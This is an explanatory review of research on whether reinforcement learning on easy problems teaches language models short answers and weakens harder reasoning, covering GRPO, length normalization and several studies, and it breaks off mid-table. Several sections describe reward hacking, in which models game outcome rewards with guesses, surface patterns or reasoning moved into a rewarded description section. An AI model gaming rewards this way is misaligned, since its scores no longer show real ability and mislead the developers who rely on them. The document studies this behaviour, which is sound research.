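# How reinforcement learning on easy problems can teach language models short answers and hinder harder reasoning

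## What is the claim about easy problems and short answers?

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning in a stage called post-training. In this stage, they give the model problems, score its responses, and adjust it to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, programming and puzzles, the score often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A model can often get an easy problem right with a short answer based on a guess or a surface pattern. Some researchers worry that a model trained on easy problems learns to give such answers and never learns the longer reasoning that hard problems need.

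The worry can be illustrated with Blocksworld, a puzzle long used in research on automated planning, in which the solver rearranges coloured blocks into a given stack. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave language models a version with four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, and unstack one from another. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing lies on top of it. If the blue block sits on the orange one and the goal is orange on blue, the plan takes four steps: unstack blue, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on blue.

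Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* that a one-step puzzle requires only one correct action out of four possible choices, so a blind guess earns the reward about a quarter of the time. If a six-step puzzle also had four choices at each step, a blind guess would succeed once in 4,096 tries. The true odds depend on the number of blocks and which moves are legal, but guessing often earns the reward on the short puzzle and practically never does on the long one.

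Parashar and colleagues at Texas A&M University write that a model that overfits to trivial tasks "prefers simplistic patterns or short answers that bypass meaningful reasoning" and then fails to learn harder tasks. By reasoning they mean the ability to extract principles from simple tasks and apply them to harder ones, so getting every one-step puzzle right by rote would not qualify. They call this reward hacking, which roughly means scoring well on a reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted it to measure. They make the claim in only a couple of sentences, as one reason for a training schedule that starts with easy problems and then phases them out. Their tables report accuracy at each level of difficulty but not answer length, so the claim about short answers needs evidence from elsewhere.

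### How the training works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for assigning a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. Because sampling is random, the same problem yields different rollouts, some right and some wrong.

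Most rollouts contain a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists as one benefit of this text that a model can spend more computation on problems that need more steps. This is why the length of an answer matters. On a six-step puzzle, for example, a model can write out where the blocks stand after each move and use that text to choose the next one. If it gives its plan immediately, it has no such record to use.

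An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Nothing constrains the reasoning that leads to the answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound derivation. DeepSeek made a small addition, rewarding the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags, and Parashar and colleagues gave partial reward for a correct format.

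Outcome rewards do not always make answers shorter. When DeepSeek used them to train R1-Zero, the model's responses grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the claim is right, something about easy problems must cause the shortening.

The algorithm in both cases was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows.

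1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same problem. DeepSeek used 64 in the earlier paper and 16 for R1-Zero; Parashar and his co-authors used eight.
2. Score each rollout. With a pure outcome reward, a correct one gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Give every token in the rollout that same advantage and update the policy. Tokens become more likely where the advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative. A cap limits the effect of large changes in probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

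In a group of eight rollouts with seven correct, the average score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.125/0.33, about +0.38, and the wrong one has −0.875/0.33, about −2.65. Training therefore pushes against the single failure seven times as strongly as it pushes toward each success. With one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

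More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8 when half the rollouts are correct, about 5.3 when seven are, and 0 when all or none are. Problems of medium difficulty therefore change the policy most. Some training recipes, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. If a run also rewards format, a group of eight wrong answers can still change the policy, but only towards better formatting.

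The usual measure of what a model can solve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For the blind guesser on one-step Blocksworld, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. On the six-step puzzle, also with four choices per step, pass@8 is about 0.2%. If GRPO sampled responses in groups of eight, about nine in ten groups would contain a rewarded guess on the short puzzle, compared with about one in 500 on the long one.

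Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate pass@k. For each problem, they draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average the results over all problems. Their coding model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Roughly, pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at large k measures how many it can solve at all.

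In a related claim, *QuestA* (2025) reports that training on easy problems may raise pass@1 but that pass@k at larger k drops on harder benchmarks, which it attributes to overfitting on shallow patterns. This describes a loss of variety among the answers, which need not mean that they get shorter. A pass@k that fails to rise also does not show that easy problems are the cause. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote among samples but did not change pass@k, after training on about 144,000 questions that ranged from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

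### Which problems count as easy

Difficulty depends on the model. One-step Blocksworld puzzles look trivial to a person, but Parashar and colleagues found that two models did no better on them than blind guessing before any reinforcement learning. When prompted to reason step by step, the small open model Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct solved 4% and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct solved 24%. After training on puzzles of all lengths, they solved 98% and 100% of the one-step puzzles. Because training moves problems between easy and hard, it is most useful to call a problem easy if the current model often solves it and hard if it almost never does.

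Studies define easy and hard problems differently. Parashar and colleagues classify Blocksworld puzzles by plan length: one step is trivial, two easy, four medium and six hard, with eight-step puzzles kept for testing. Two of their other datasets, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K and the multiple-choice algebra questions of AQuA, have no difficulty labels, so they sampled 20 responses to each question and grouped the questions by error rate. They describe these groups both as quartiles of the error distribution and as fixed bands (trivial up to 25% errors, easy up to 50%, medium up to 75%, hard above that). The two descriptions match only if the error rates are evenly spread.

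Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, a study of how to train on hard problems, instead measure difficulty by the model's success rate before training. The model solves their "easy" problems about 30% of the time and their "easier" ones about 60%. A problem enters their hard set only if the model fails all 128 attempts. They let each attempt run to 32,000 tokens, because a tight limit cuts off long answers and makes easy problems look hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) calls a problem hard after only eight failures.

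These labels are not consistent across studies. Qu and colleagues would classify a problem with a 30% success rate as easy, but it would fall in the medium band on GSM8K. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, it has about a two-in-three chance of failing all eight attempts, so the eight-attempt rule would usually count the problem as hard. In 128 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve it at least once. Findings about whether easy problems help or harm may therefore differ simply because the studies trained on different kinds of problem.

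### The three links

The claim is really a chain, and each link could fail while the others hold:

1. On easy problems, short answers earn reward.
2. Training then makes short answers more likely than long ones.
3. The preference carries over to hard problems and stops learning there.

Short answers plausibly earn reward in one-step Blocksworld, but it is less clear how far this extends. Most mathematics problems have too many possible answers for a blind guess to succeed often, so a correct short answer has to come from a surface pattern or from a calculation that the model can do without writing it out. Only the surface pattern is a shortcut, meaning a method that works on easy training problems and fails on harder ones. Leaving out unnecessary steps is efficient, and a model that does so on easy problems may still write at length when a problem requires it.

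Models can also get unearned reward on hard problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives the example of a geometry problem from its hard set, which the model answered with a boxed 40 and no reasoning. The answer was correct, so it earned the reward. Lucky answers are rarer on hard problems, but each one counts for more. If one is the only success in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, seven times that of each correct answer in a group with seven successes.

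Rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach a model to prefer short ones, because the advantage contains no term for length. In the group with seven successes, a one-line correct answer and a three-page one both get +0.38. Something else has to favor the short answer for it to gain on the long one. This can happen only for a limited time, because an easy problem loses most of its influence as the model masters it. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight still contain a failure, and in the other 92% every answer has an advantage of zero.

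Still, there is some sign that easy problems tilt models toward direct answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tracked models during training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Easy problems mainly strengthened features associated with direct answers and basic computation, and suppressed those associated with deliberate reasoning. Even so, models trained only on easy problems made stable gains on mathematics benchmarks, though smaller ones than models trained on medium problems.

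The link to hard problems is probably the most difficult to establish, because learning on hard problems tends to stall anyway. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a standard collection of mathematics problems, it solved fewer than half of them even once in 32 attempts. A problem on which every rollout fails provides no advantages to learn from, whatever else is in the training set. A model trained on easy problems might therefore fail at hard ones for other reasons, so it has to be compared with the same model trained on fewer easy problems or none. Even then, short answers might not be the cause of any difference. Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems slowed progress on hard ones, but they attribute this to a bias in training towards problems that already yield reward, not to the length of answers. To support the claim about short answers, an experiment would have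 to show that the model also answers hard problems briefly and does worse on them for that reason.

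## Why would reward on easy problems favour short answers?

A correct answer earns the same reward at any length, which is the main difficulty for the claim that reward on easy problems favours short answers. Suppose a model answers an easy problem briefly half the time and at length the other half, and both kinds of answer are right 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the model gave only short answers or only long ones.

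The same holds for the updates that the reward produces. The policy gradient, the change in the model's parameters that raises expected reward fastest, is an average over rollouts. Each rollout contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by its reward minus a baseline. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models and shows that the baseline does not change the expected gradient. The formula has no separate factor for the number of tokens. If short and long answers succeed equally often, the updates towards brevity from successful short answers cancel the updates away from it from failed ones, and the updates from long answers cancel in the same way.

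Chance can still change how long the model's answers are. In a group of eight rollouts, the short ones may happen to do better, and the update then favours short answers. But chance alone would make some runs drift towards short answers and others towards long ones. A consistent preference for short answers requires either that they are right more often or that the algorithm gives them more weight.

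### When short answers are right more often

A toy model with invented numbers makes the first possibility precise. Let the policy answer briefly with probability s and at length otherwise, with the same s for every problem. Write s as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that training can adjust θ freely. If short answers earn R_short on average and long ones R_long, the expected reward is

J = s·R_short + (1 − s)·R_long

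and its slope with respect to θ is

dJ/dθ = s(1 − s)(R_short − R_long).

The factor s(1 − s) is never negative, so it affects only the speed of learning, which is slow when the model almost always answers in the same style. The difference in reward sets the direction.

Now suppose that short answers succeed on 90% of easy problems and long answers on 80%, while on hard problems the figures are 2% and 30%. If a share e of the training problems is easy, then

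R_short − R_long = 0.10e − 0.28(1 − e) = 0.38e − 0.28.

Long and short answers earn the same average score when e, the share of easy problems, is 0.28/0.38, or about 74%. Training favours short answers above that share and long answers below it. If 90% of the problems are easy, a model that always answers briefly scores 81.2%, compared with 75% for one that always answers at length. Training would then raise the average score while success on hard problems fell from 30% towards 2%.

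GRPO's division by the standard deviation hardly matters here. With groups of eight, the threshold stays between about 73% and 76% as s goes from 50% to 99%.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that short answers have a ten-point advantage on easy problems. If both styles succeed equally often there, the difference becomes −0.28(1 − e), which is negative if the training set contains any hard problems. Easy problems then weaken the pull towards long answers but can never reverse it.

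The other assumption is that s is the same for every problem. If the policy has separate probabilities for easy and hard problems, each follows its own slope. The model then learns to be brief on easy problems and thorough on hard ones, and scores 90% and 30% respectively, the best available on each. A real model reads the problem before it answers, so it can vary its style to some extent, but only experiments can show how well it does so.

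Long answers could do worse on easy problems. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a ten-step answer is right about 90% of the time and a 22-step answer about 80%. Long answers are also more likely to hit a limit on response length and fail because they are unfinished. But a model that checks its work may benefit from the extra steps.

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), a study of models that switch between short and long answers, tested two existing models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one trained to answer concisely and one trained for long reasoning. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the concise model got 85.7% right with 447 tokens on average, and the reasoning model got 83.5% with 1,919. On the AIME 2024 competition, the concise model got 11.3% with 1,128 tokens, and the reasoning model got 28.0% with 18,063. As in the toy model, short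 answers did better on easy problems and long answers did better on hard ones, but the advantage on easy problems was much smaller. These figures put the threshold at about 88%.

Those were two different models, however. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a single model to write in both styles, using three different training sets. With each, the short style was slightly less accurate, even on GSM8K. The gap was smallest when the short style scored 82.0% against 82.5%. On those numbers, rewarding accuracy alone would not favour short answers, however many easy problems the training set contains.

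Weak models may be an exception. Before training, the Qwen model used by Parashar and colleagues solved so few one-step Blocksworld puzzles by step-by-step reasoning that blind guessing would have earned about six times as much reward. Guessing probably loses this advantage during training, since the trained model solved nearly all of these puzzles.

Raw correlations between length and accuracy are misleading, though they look much stronger than any of the above. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that, across 16,384 rollouts, accuracy fell from 92% in the shortest tenth to 14% among those that reached the length limit. Part of this gap presumably arises because hard problems lead to both longer answers and more errors. GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so only differences among those rollouts affect its advantages.

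### How dividing by length changes the update

In its original form, GRPO also applies length normalization, which the previous section left out: it averages each rollout's contribution over the tokens in that rollout. If two correct answers both have an advantage of +0.38, each token gets a weight of 0.0038 in a 100-token answer and 0.00038 in a 1,000-token answer. This favours short answers when they are correct. Among wrong answers it favours long ones, because each token in the 100-token answer is penalized ten times as much as each token in the 1,000-token answer.

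Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias and found the same division in five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose published formula does not contain it. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and also drops the division by the standard deviation.

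They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both the original GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under the original GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. The bias therefore showed up mainly as long wrong answers, with little sign of a drift towards short correct ones.

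Length normalization gives short correct answers extra credit and short wrong answers an extra penalty. If wrong answers are as likely to be short as correct ones, these effects cancel out on average, even on easy problems where most rollouts are correct, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. With seven correct rollouts out of eight, for example, the successes together get +2.65 and the single failure gets −2.65. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't make length normalization shorten answers, although Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) say roughly that it does in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, and that low accuracy leads to longer ones.

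The toy model shows the same thing. Suppose short answers have L_short tokens and long ones L_long, and the advantage is the score minus the average for that problem. The slope for a single problem becomes

s(1 − s)(R_short − R_long) × [(1 − s)/L_short + s/L_long].

The bracket is always positive, so on a single problem length normalization changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

Length normalization can change the direction in which s moves when the training set mixes easy and hard problems. If answers to hard problems are five times as long in both styles, normalization cuts each hard problem's influence on s to a fifth. The share of easy problems needed to favour short answers then drops from 74% to about 36%. In this toy model, the main effect of length normalization is to let easy problems outweigh hard ones. It could also act more slowly, by reinforcing the content of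 short correct answers faster than the content of long ones until a difference in accuracy appears.

*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an exact example of how badly dividing by length can distort learning on an easy problem. The policy chooses among three responses: a wrong one of 100 steps with probability 10%, a correct one of a single step with probability 10%, and a correct one of 100 steps with probability 80%, so it succeeds 90% of the time. The ordinary gradient favours both correct responses, the long one more strongly because it is more common. With length normalization, the one-step response counts a hundred times as much as a 100-step one each time it occurs. It gains probability at the expense of the long correct response, and the probability of failure also rises.

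With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the long response is more than about 33 times as long as the short one. The result also concerns a single small update in an algorithm that samples one rollout per problem. In another of Schwab's simulations, length-normalized training reduced reward at first but later overtook training without normalization.

Experiments that separate correct from incorrect responses suggest that the bias often lengthens responses more strongly than it shortens them. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to GRPO spreading credit evenly over all tokens and scaling it by length. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Besides GRPO, they used a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own answers after a program has checked them. When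 they used this method with only the correct answers, response length stayed roughly constant. When they also trained against the wrong answers, responses grew longer, mostly the incorrect ones. If the bonus for short correct answers were strong, training on correct answers alone should have shortened them.

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model only on correct rollouts and another only on incorrect ones. Limiting answers to 8,192 tokens at test time lowered the first copy's AIME 2024 score by 1.3 points and the second's by 3.9. This suggests that, as expected, the first copy relied less on very long answers.

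Successes and failures can also stop cancelling out. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that this can happen in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that discards a whole rollout when its probability has shifted too far since sampling. With common settings, GSPO discards failures more often than successes. Successes then dominate the update, and length normalization favours the short ones. Under otherwise identical settings, the answers of the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

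The choice of training problems also affected answer length. With GSPO, answers got shorter when the researchers trained only on ViRL39K, a mixed collection of science, chart and social-science questions, and longer when they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning. This fits the idea that answers can shrink when training includes too few demanding problems, although the two collections differ in subject as well as difficulty.

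Liu, Yin and colleagues proposed a correction, LUSPO, that multiplies each rollout's loss by its length to cancel the division. Compared with GSPO, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by up to 2.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 6.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Their reward also penalized answers close to the length limit, so these runs did not use a pure outcome reward.

*Thinkless* comes closest to the toy model in practice. Fang and colleagues trained their model to begin each response with a single token that selects the short or long mode, so the probability of the short-mode token corresponds to s. Length normalization divides this first token's weight by the length of everything after it. On the MATH-500 benchmark, long responses had about six times as many tokens as short ones, so the long-mode token got about a sixth of the weight of the short-mode token.

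With ordinary GRPO, the model collapsed into the short mode, choosing it for easy and hard problems alike. Within 120 updates of 1,024 rollouts each, fewer than ten long responses remained. Fang and colleagues then gave the mode token a fixed weight that did not depend on response length. The share of short responses fell at first, while long ones were more accurate, and rose later as the short ones improved. The final model used the long mode for 13% of GSM8K problems, 52% of MATH-500 problems and all AIME 2024 problems. It solved 27.3% of the AIME problems, close to the original reasoning model's 28.0%.

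The reward in this study was slightly lower for a correct long answer than for a correct short one, so it did favour short answers. But both runs used the same reward, and only the one with length normalization on the mode token collapsed. In the other run, the model learned to choose its answer length for each problem, which largely removes the conflict between easy and hard problems.

### Brevity after success, length after failure

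Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that training shortens a model's answers when it succeeds and lengthens them when it fails. Their main argument is about PPO, which trains a second network to predict, at each token, how much reward the response will earn.

In PPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the later changes in the predicted reward, with each change shrunk by a factor λ for each token of distance. A typical λ is 0.95. Suppose the prediction barely moves until the end, when the actual reward differs from it by R. The last token gets R, the one before it 0.95R, the one before that 0.9025R, and so on. For any long response, these add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, so the average over T tokens is about 20R/T. With R = 1, the average is about 0.2 for a 100-token answer and 0.02 for a 1,000-token answer.

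PPO minimizes a loss that is roughly the negative of this average. Short answers have the lower loss when the reward is positive, and long answers have the lower loss when it is negative, because they spread the penalty over more tokens. Most of this effect again comes from dividing by T. A weakness of the argument is that it compares values of the loss, whereas PPO uses the gradient of the loss to change the policy.

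Fatemi and colleagues object to the explanation behind Dr. GRPO because a longer answer not only increases the divisor but also adds terms to the sum. But they reach a similar conclusion about GRPO with a different argument. Of two correct answers, GRPO usually reinforces the first token of the shorter one more strongly. They add that rewarding a correct answer makes the model more likely to stop where that answer stopped, while penalizing a wrong answer makes it less likely to stop where that one did. This is true but incomplete, because rewarding a correct answer of 1,000 tokens also reinforces 999 choices to keep writing.

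They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote very long answers. They made three training sets of four AIME 2024 problems each, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, and on all three sets, answers became shorter as accuracy rose. When they ran PPO on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, answers grew longer.

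The first result supports a link between success and short answers, but not one specific to easy problems. The model failed most of the time even on the easiest set, and its answers to the hardest set shortened too. A simpler explanation is that this model's correct answers were shorter to begin with. On AIME 2024 they averaged 7,462 tokens, against 14,269 for its wrong ones, although this comparison again mixes problems of different difficulty. The PPO reward may have added to the effect, because it gave −0.5 for a wrong final answer but −1 for a response without a boxed answer, and responses that run out of space usually lack one.

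The shorter style carried over to other problems. After PPO training on just eight MATH problems, the same model's average length on AIME 2024 fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30.0%. With 30 questions and four samples each, that drop in accuracy could easily be chance. On MATH-500, length fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens and accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. The researchers picked versions of the model that gave short answers at reasonable accuracy, so these figures show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Still, much of the model's earlier output was apparently unnecessary, even on competition problems.

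Answers can also become very short for reasons unrelated to easy problems. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolvable problems, every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model was left to train the model. Responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty.

### What decides the direction

An obvious objection to the claim is that reinforcement learning usually makes answers longer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the steps of a solution, gives a condition that covers both cases: GRPO lengthens answers when, and only when, correct rollouts are longer than incorrect ones. Setting length normalization aside, the reason is simple. Multiply each rollout's advantage by its length and add up the results for a group of G rollouts, c of them correct. The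 total is

√(c(G − c)) × (average correct length − average incorrect length).

The share of correct rollouts affects only the size of this total, while its sign depends on whether the correct or incorrect rollouts are longer. An easy problem therefore doesn't inherently favour short or long answers. Training on it encourages longer answers if the model fails by answering too hastily, and shorter ones if the model fails by straying from the problem or reaching the length limit.

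The choice of starting model probably explains much of the difference between R1-Zero and the runs of Fatemi and colleagues. R1-Zero started from a model that did not habitually reason at length, and extra working often turned its wrong answers into right ones. Fatemi and colleagues started from a distilled model that already wrote thousands of tokens, and many of its failures were very long. The same training set could therefore lengthen one model's answers and shorten another's.

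The condition describes the push from a single problem, but problems also affect each other through shared parameters. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, followed problems that their model already solved on every attempt at the start of training. Such problems give GRPO no gradient, yet their answers grew longer during training, as did the answers to solved test problems. Problems that give no gradient are common. With eight rollouts per problem, Mu and colleagues found that more than half of the problems in two popular collections were always solved or never solved.

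Wu and colleagues attribute this to spillover from hard problems. They found that words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new line of reasoning, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. The evidence is indirect, because they did not analyze a run without hard problems. They also kept length normalization, so light penalties for long wrong answers may have contributed to the growth.

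If training on hard problems can lengthen answers to easy ones, training on easy problems can presumably shorten answers to hard ones. Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that gives some evidence for this. When every rollout for a problem is correct, they truncate any that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and score it again. The truncated rollout usually lacks a final answer and so counts as a failure, which teaches the model to avoid extreme length on problems it has mastered. This affected only about 0.5% of responses.

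After this training, the average answer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Training also capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, which penalizes long answers on every problem, but this truncation cannot explain the whole drop. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 52.2%, so the shorter answers did not come with worse reasoning on hard problems.

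## In which training runs did answers become too short?

Two research groups and one independent developer have reported training runs in which answers became very short and, in their view, reasoning suffered. The groups trained models on questions about images and sounds and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. The developer trained a text model and also rewarded brevity.

### Short answers about images and sounds

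In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) make almost the same claim as Parashar and colleagues. They write that GRPO leads a model to answer easy training questions with short, uninformative reasoning, and that the model then fails on harder questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text, with groups of eight rollouts. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags.

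One test question gives the sizes of shipments in a stem-and-leaf plot, which lists numbers by their tens digit and then their units digit. The row for 5 contains the digits 0, 3 and 9, so there were shipments of 50, 53 and 59 boxes. The model had to say how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes, and the correct answer is zero. The trained model wrote that it needed to look for the number 56 in the plot, then answered 1 without reading the row.

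To remedy this, the researchers made the model describe the image before reasoning about it. They added a small reward whenever the language part of the same model could answer the question from the description alone. A model trained this way listed all eleven shipments, found no 56 among them and answered 0.

To measure the effect, Xia and colleagues trained the model on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and tested it on two benchmarks of mathematical questions with images:

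| Training | MathVista (%) | MathVision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 |
| GRPO with a description first | 62.6 | 20.9 |
| The same, with a reward for the description | 64.6 | 22.7 |

Plain GRPO lowered both scores, but only by 2.5 and 0.9 points, and the researchers report no repeated runs. When they used plain GRPO to train on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about general scenes, scores rose slightly on both test benchmarks. Training with it on all eleven of their datasets combined, 272,600 questions, raised three scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points and lowered a fourth from 82.1 to 78.6. Across the eight comparisons, the model trained with plain GRPO did better than the untrained one in five.

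The link to easy questions has even less support. Xia and colleagues did not sort the training questions by difficulty or train a model on hard questions alone, so their only evidence that easy questions taught the habit is a set of examples. They also suggest a second explanation, that the model often ignored the image and answered from patterns in the question's wording, which would leave it little to write about the image. Describing the image lengthens the answer and also makes the model use the image, so either change could explain the better scores.

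The most extreme case of missing reasoning came from the researchers' own method, not from plain GRPO. When they cut the penalty for drifting from the original model to a fifth of its usual strength, the model wrote a short chain of reasoning in the description section and left the reasoning section empty. They call this reward hacking. The extra reward may have encouraged it, because a description that already contains the reasoning makes the question easier to answer. The researchers had anticipated this and told the grading model to reject such descriptions.

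That run scored 60.7% on MathVista and 18.7% on MathVision. With the penalty at its usual strength, the model's output first grew into long, meaningless text and then fell back to about 100 tokens, but the scores were almost the same, at 60.9% and 19.3%. The best scores in the table came from a penalty that weakened gradually during training. Two runs that went wrong in opposite ways ended with similar accuracy, so it is hard to blame short reasoning in particular for their lower scores.

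Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, reported a more complete collapse in response length. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound, on 40,176 questions about audio clips. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. With plain GRPO, responses stayed the same length briefly, then shrank to almost nothing by the end of the 400 updates.

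In one test clip, a boy asks his uncle for an impression, and the uncle groans, "No, not the kryptonite!" The boy says that this is Superman, and the uncle replies, "Thank you, I've been practicing a lot." The question asks why the uncle gives this reply, and the correct option is that he thinks his nephew is praising him. The model trained with plain GRPO wrote one line and chose the option that he wants to explain that he is imitating Superman, which matched the most conspicuous word in the clip.

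The researchers then added a reward for the reasoning itself. For each question, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response identifies the sounds that rule out a wrong option. During training it discarded criteria that all rollouts passed or all failed, and wrote new ones. In a final version, the researchers also subtracted a small amount of reward for each token of reasoning. They tested all versions on three benchmarks of audio questions:

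| Training | MMAU (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) | Response length in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 | – |
| Plain GRPO | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 | fell to nearly zero |
| With criteria for reasoning | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 | grew out of control |
| With criteria and a length penalty | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 | stayed stable |

The model that had almost stopped writing out its reasoning still scored ten points higher on MMAU than the original model. The added rewards raised its score by another 2.7 to 3.6 points, so the collapse may have lowered accuracy, but by much less than training had raised it. More text did not always help, since the best version explicitly penalized length. When Yu and colleagues used a weaker model to write and apply the criteria, accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO, so the quality of the criteria evidently mattered a great deal.

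Long reasoning may add little on many of these questions. One training question asks whether a clip of footsteps in dry vegetation comes from a field, a wood, the sea or some other watery place. A model that can hear the difference hardly needs a chain of thought. The MMSU results are consistent with this explanation. From the original model to the best version, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.8% on perception questions, but only from 79.8% to 80.5% on reasoning questions.

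With four options, a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, as in one-step Blocksworld, so models could plausibly learn to guess on audio questions. But the researchers did not group the questions by difficulty or compare the lengths of correct and incorrect rollouts. Their results show that answers can collapse under a plain outcome reward, but not that easy questions were the cause.

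### A training mix of mostly short tasks

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a text model that lost much more accuracy as its answers shrank. The model, Metis-1.6 Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters and was built by a single developer. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote very long answers, with a median of 23,400 tokens on AIME problems. Some of that length was unnecessary. Logos had learned from other models' solutions, some of which re-checked a finished answer four to seven times, and it had learned to do the same.

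The first stage of reinforcement learning used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt. Formatting and tool-calling tasks, such as writing a correctly structured function call, made up 75.3% of the prompts. The other 24.7% were mathematics problems with numerical answers, and there were no science questions. Vollmer writes that this stage rewarded brevity, but gives a formula for a length reward only for the next stage. The developer also lowered the limit on response length in steps, from 49,152 to 20,480 tokens.

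The table below gives accuracy when Logos reasoned before answering, with the median number of tokens in brackets. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro are broad multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Before | After 198 updates | After 264 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
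| IFEval | 71.1% (1,197) | 84.5% (243) | 80.8% (119) |
| MMLU | 68.0% (1,465) | 66.1% (255) | 65.4% (163) |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.1% (5,590) | 54.3% (1,192) | 53.4% (693) |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.0% (13,857) | 43.4% (2,687) | 35.9% (978) |
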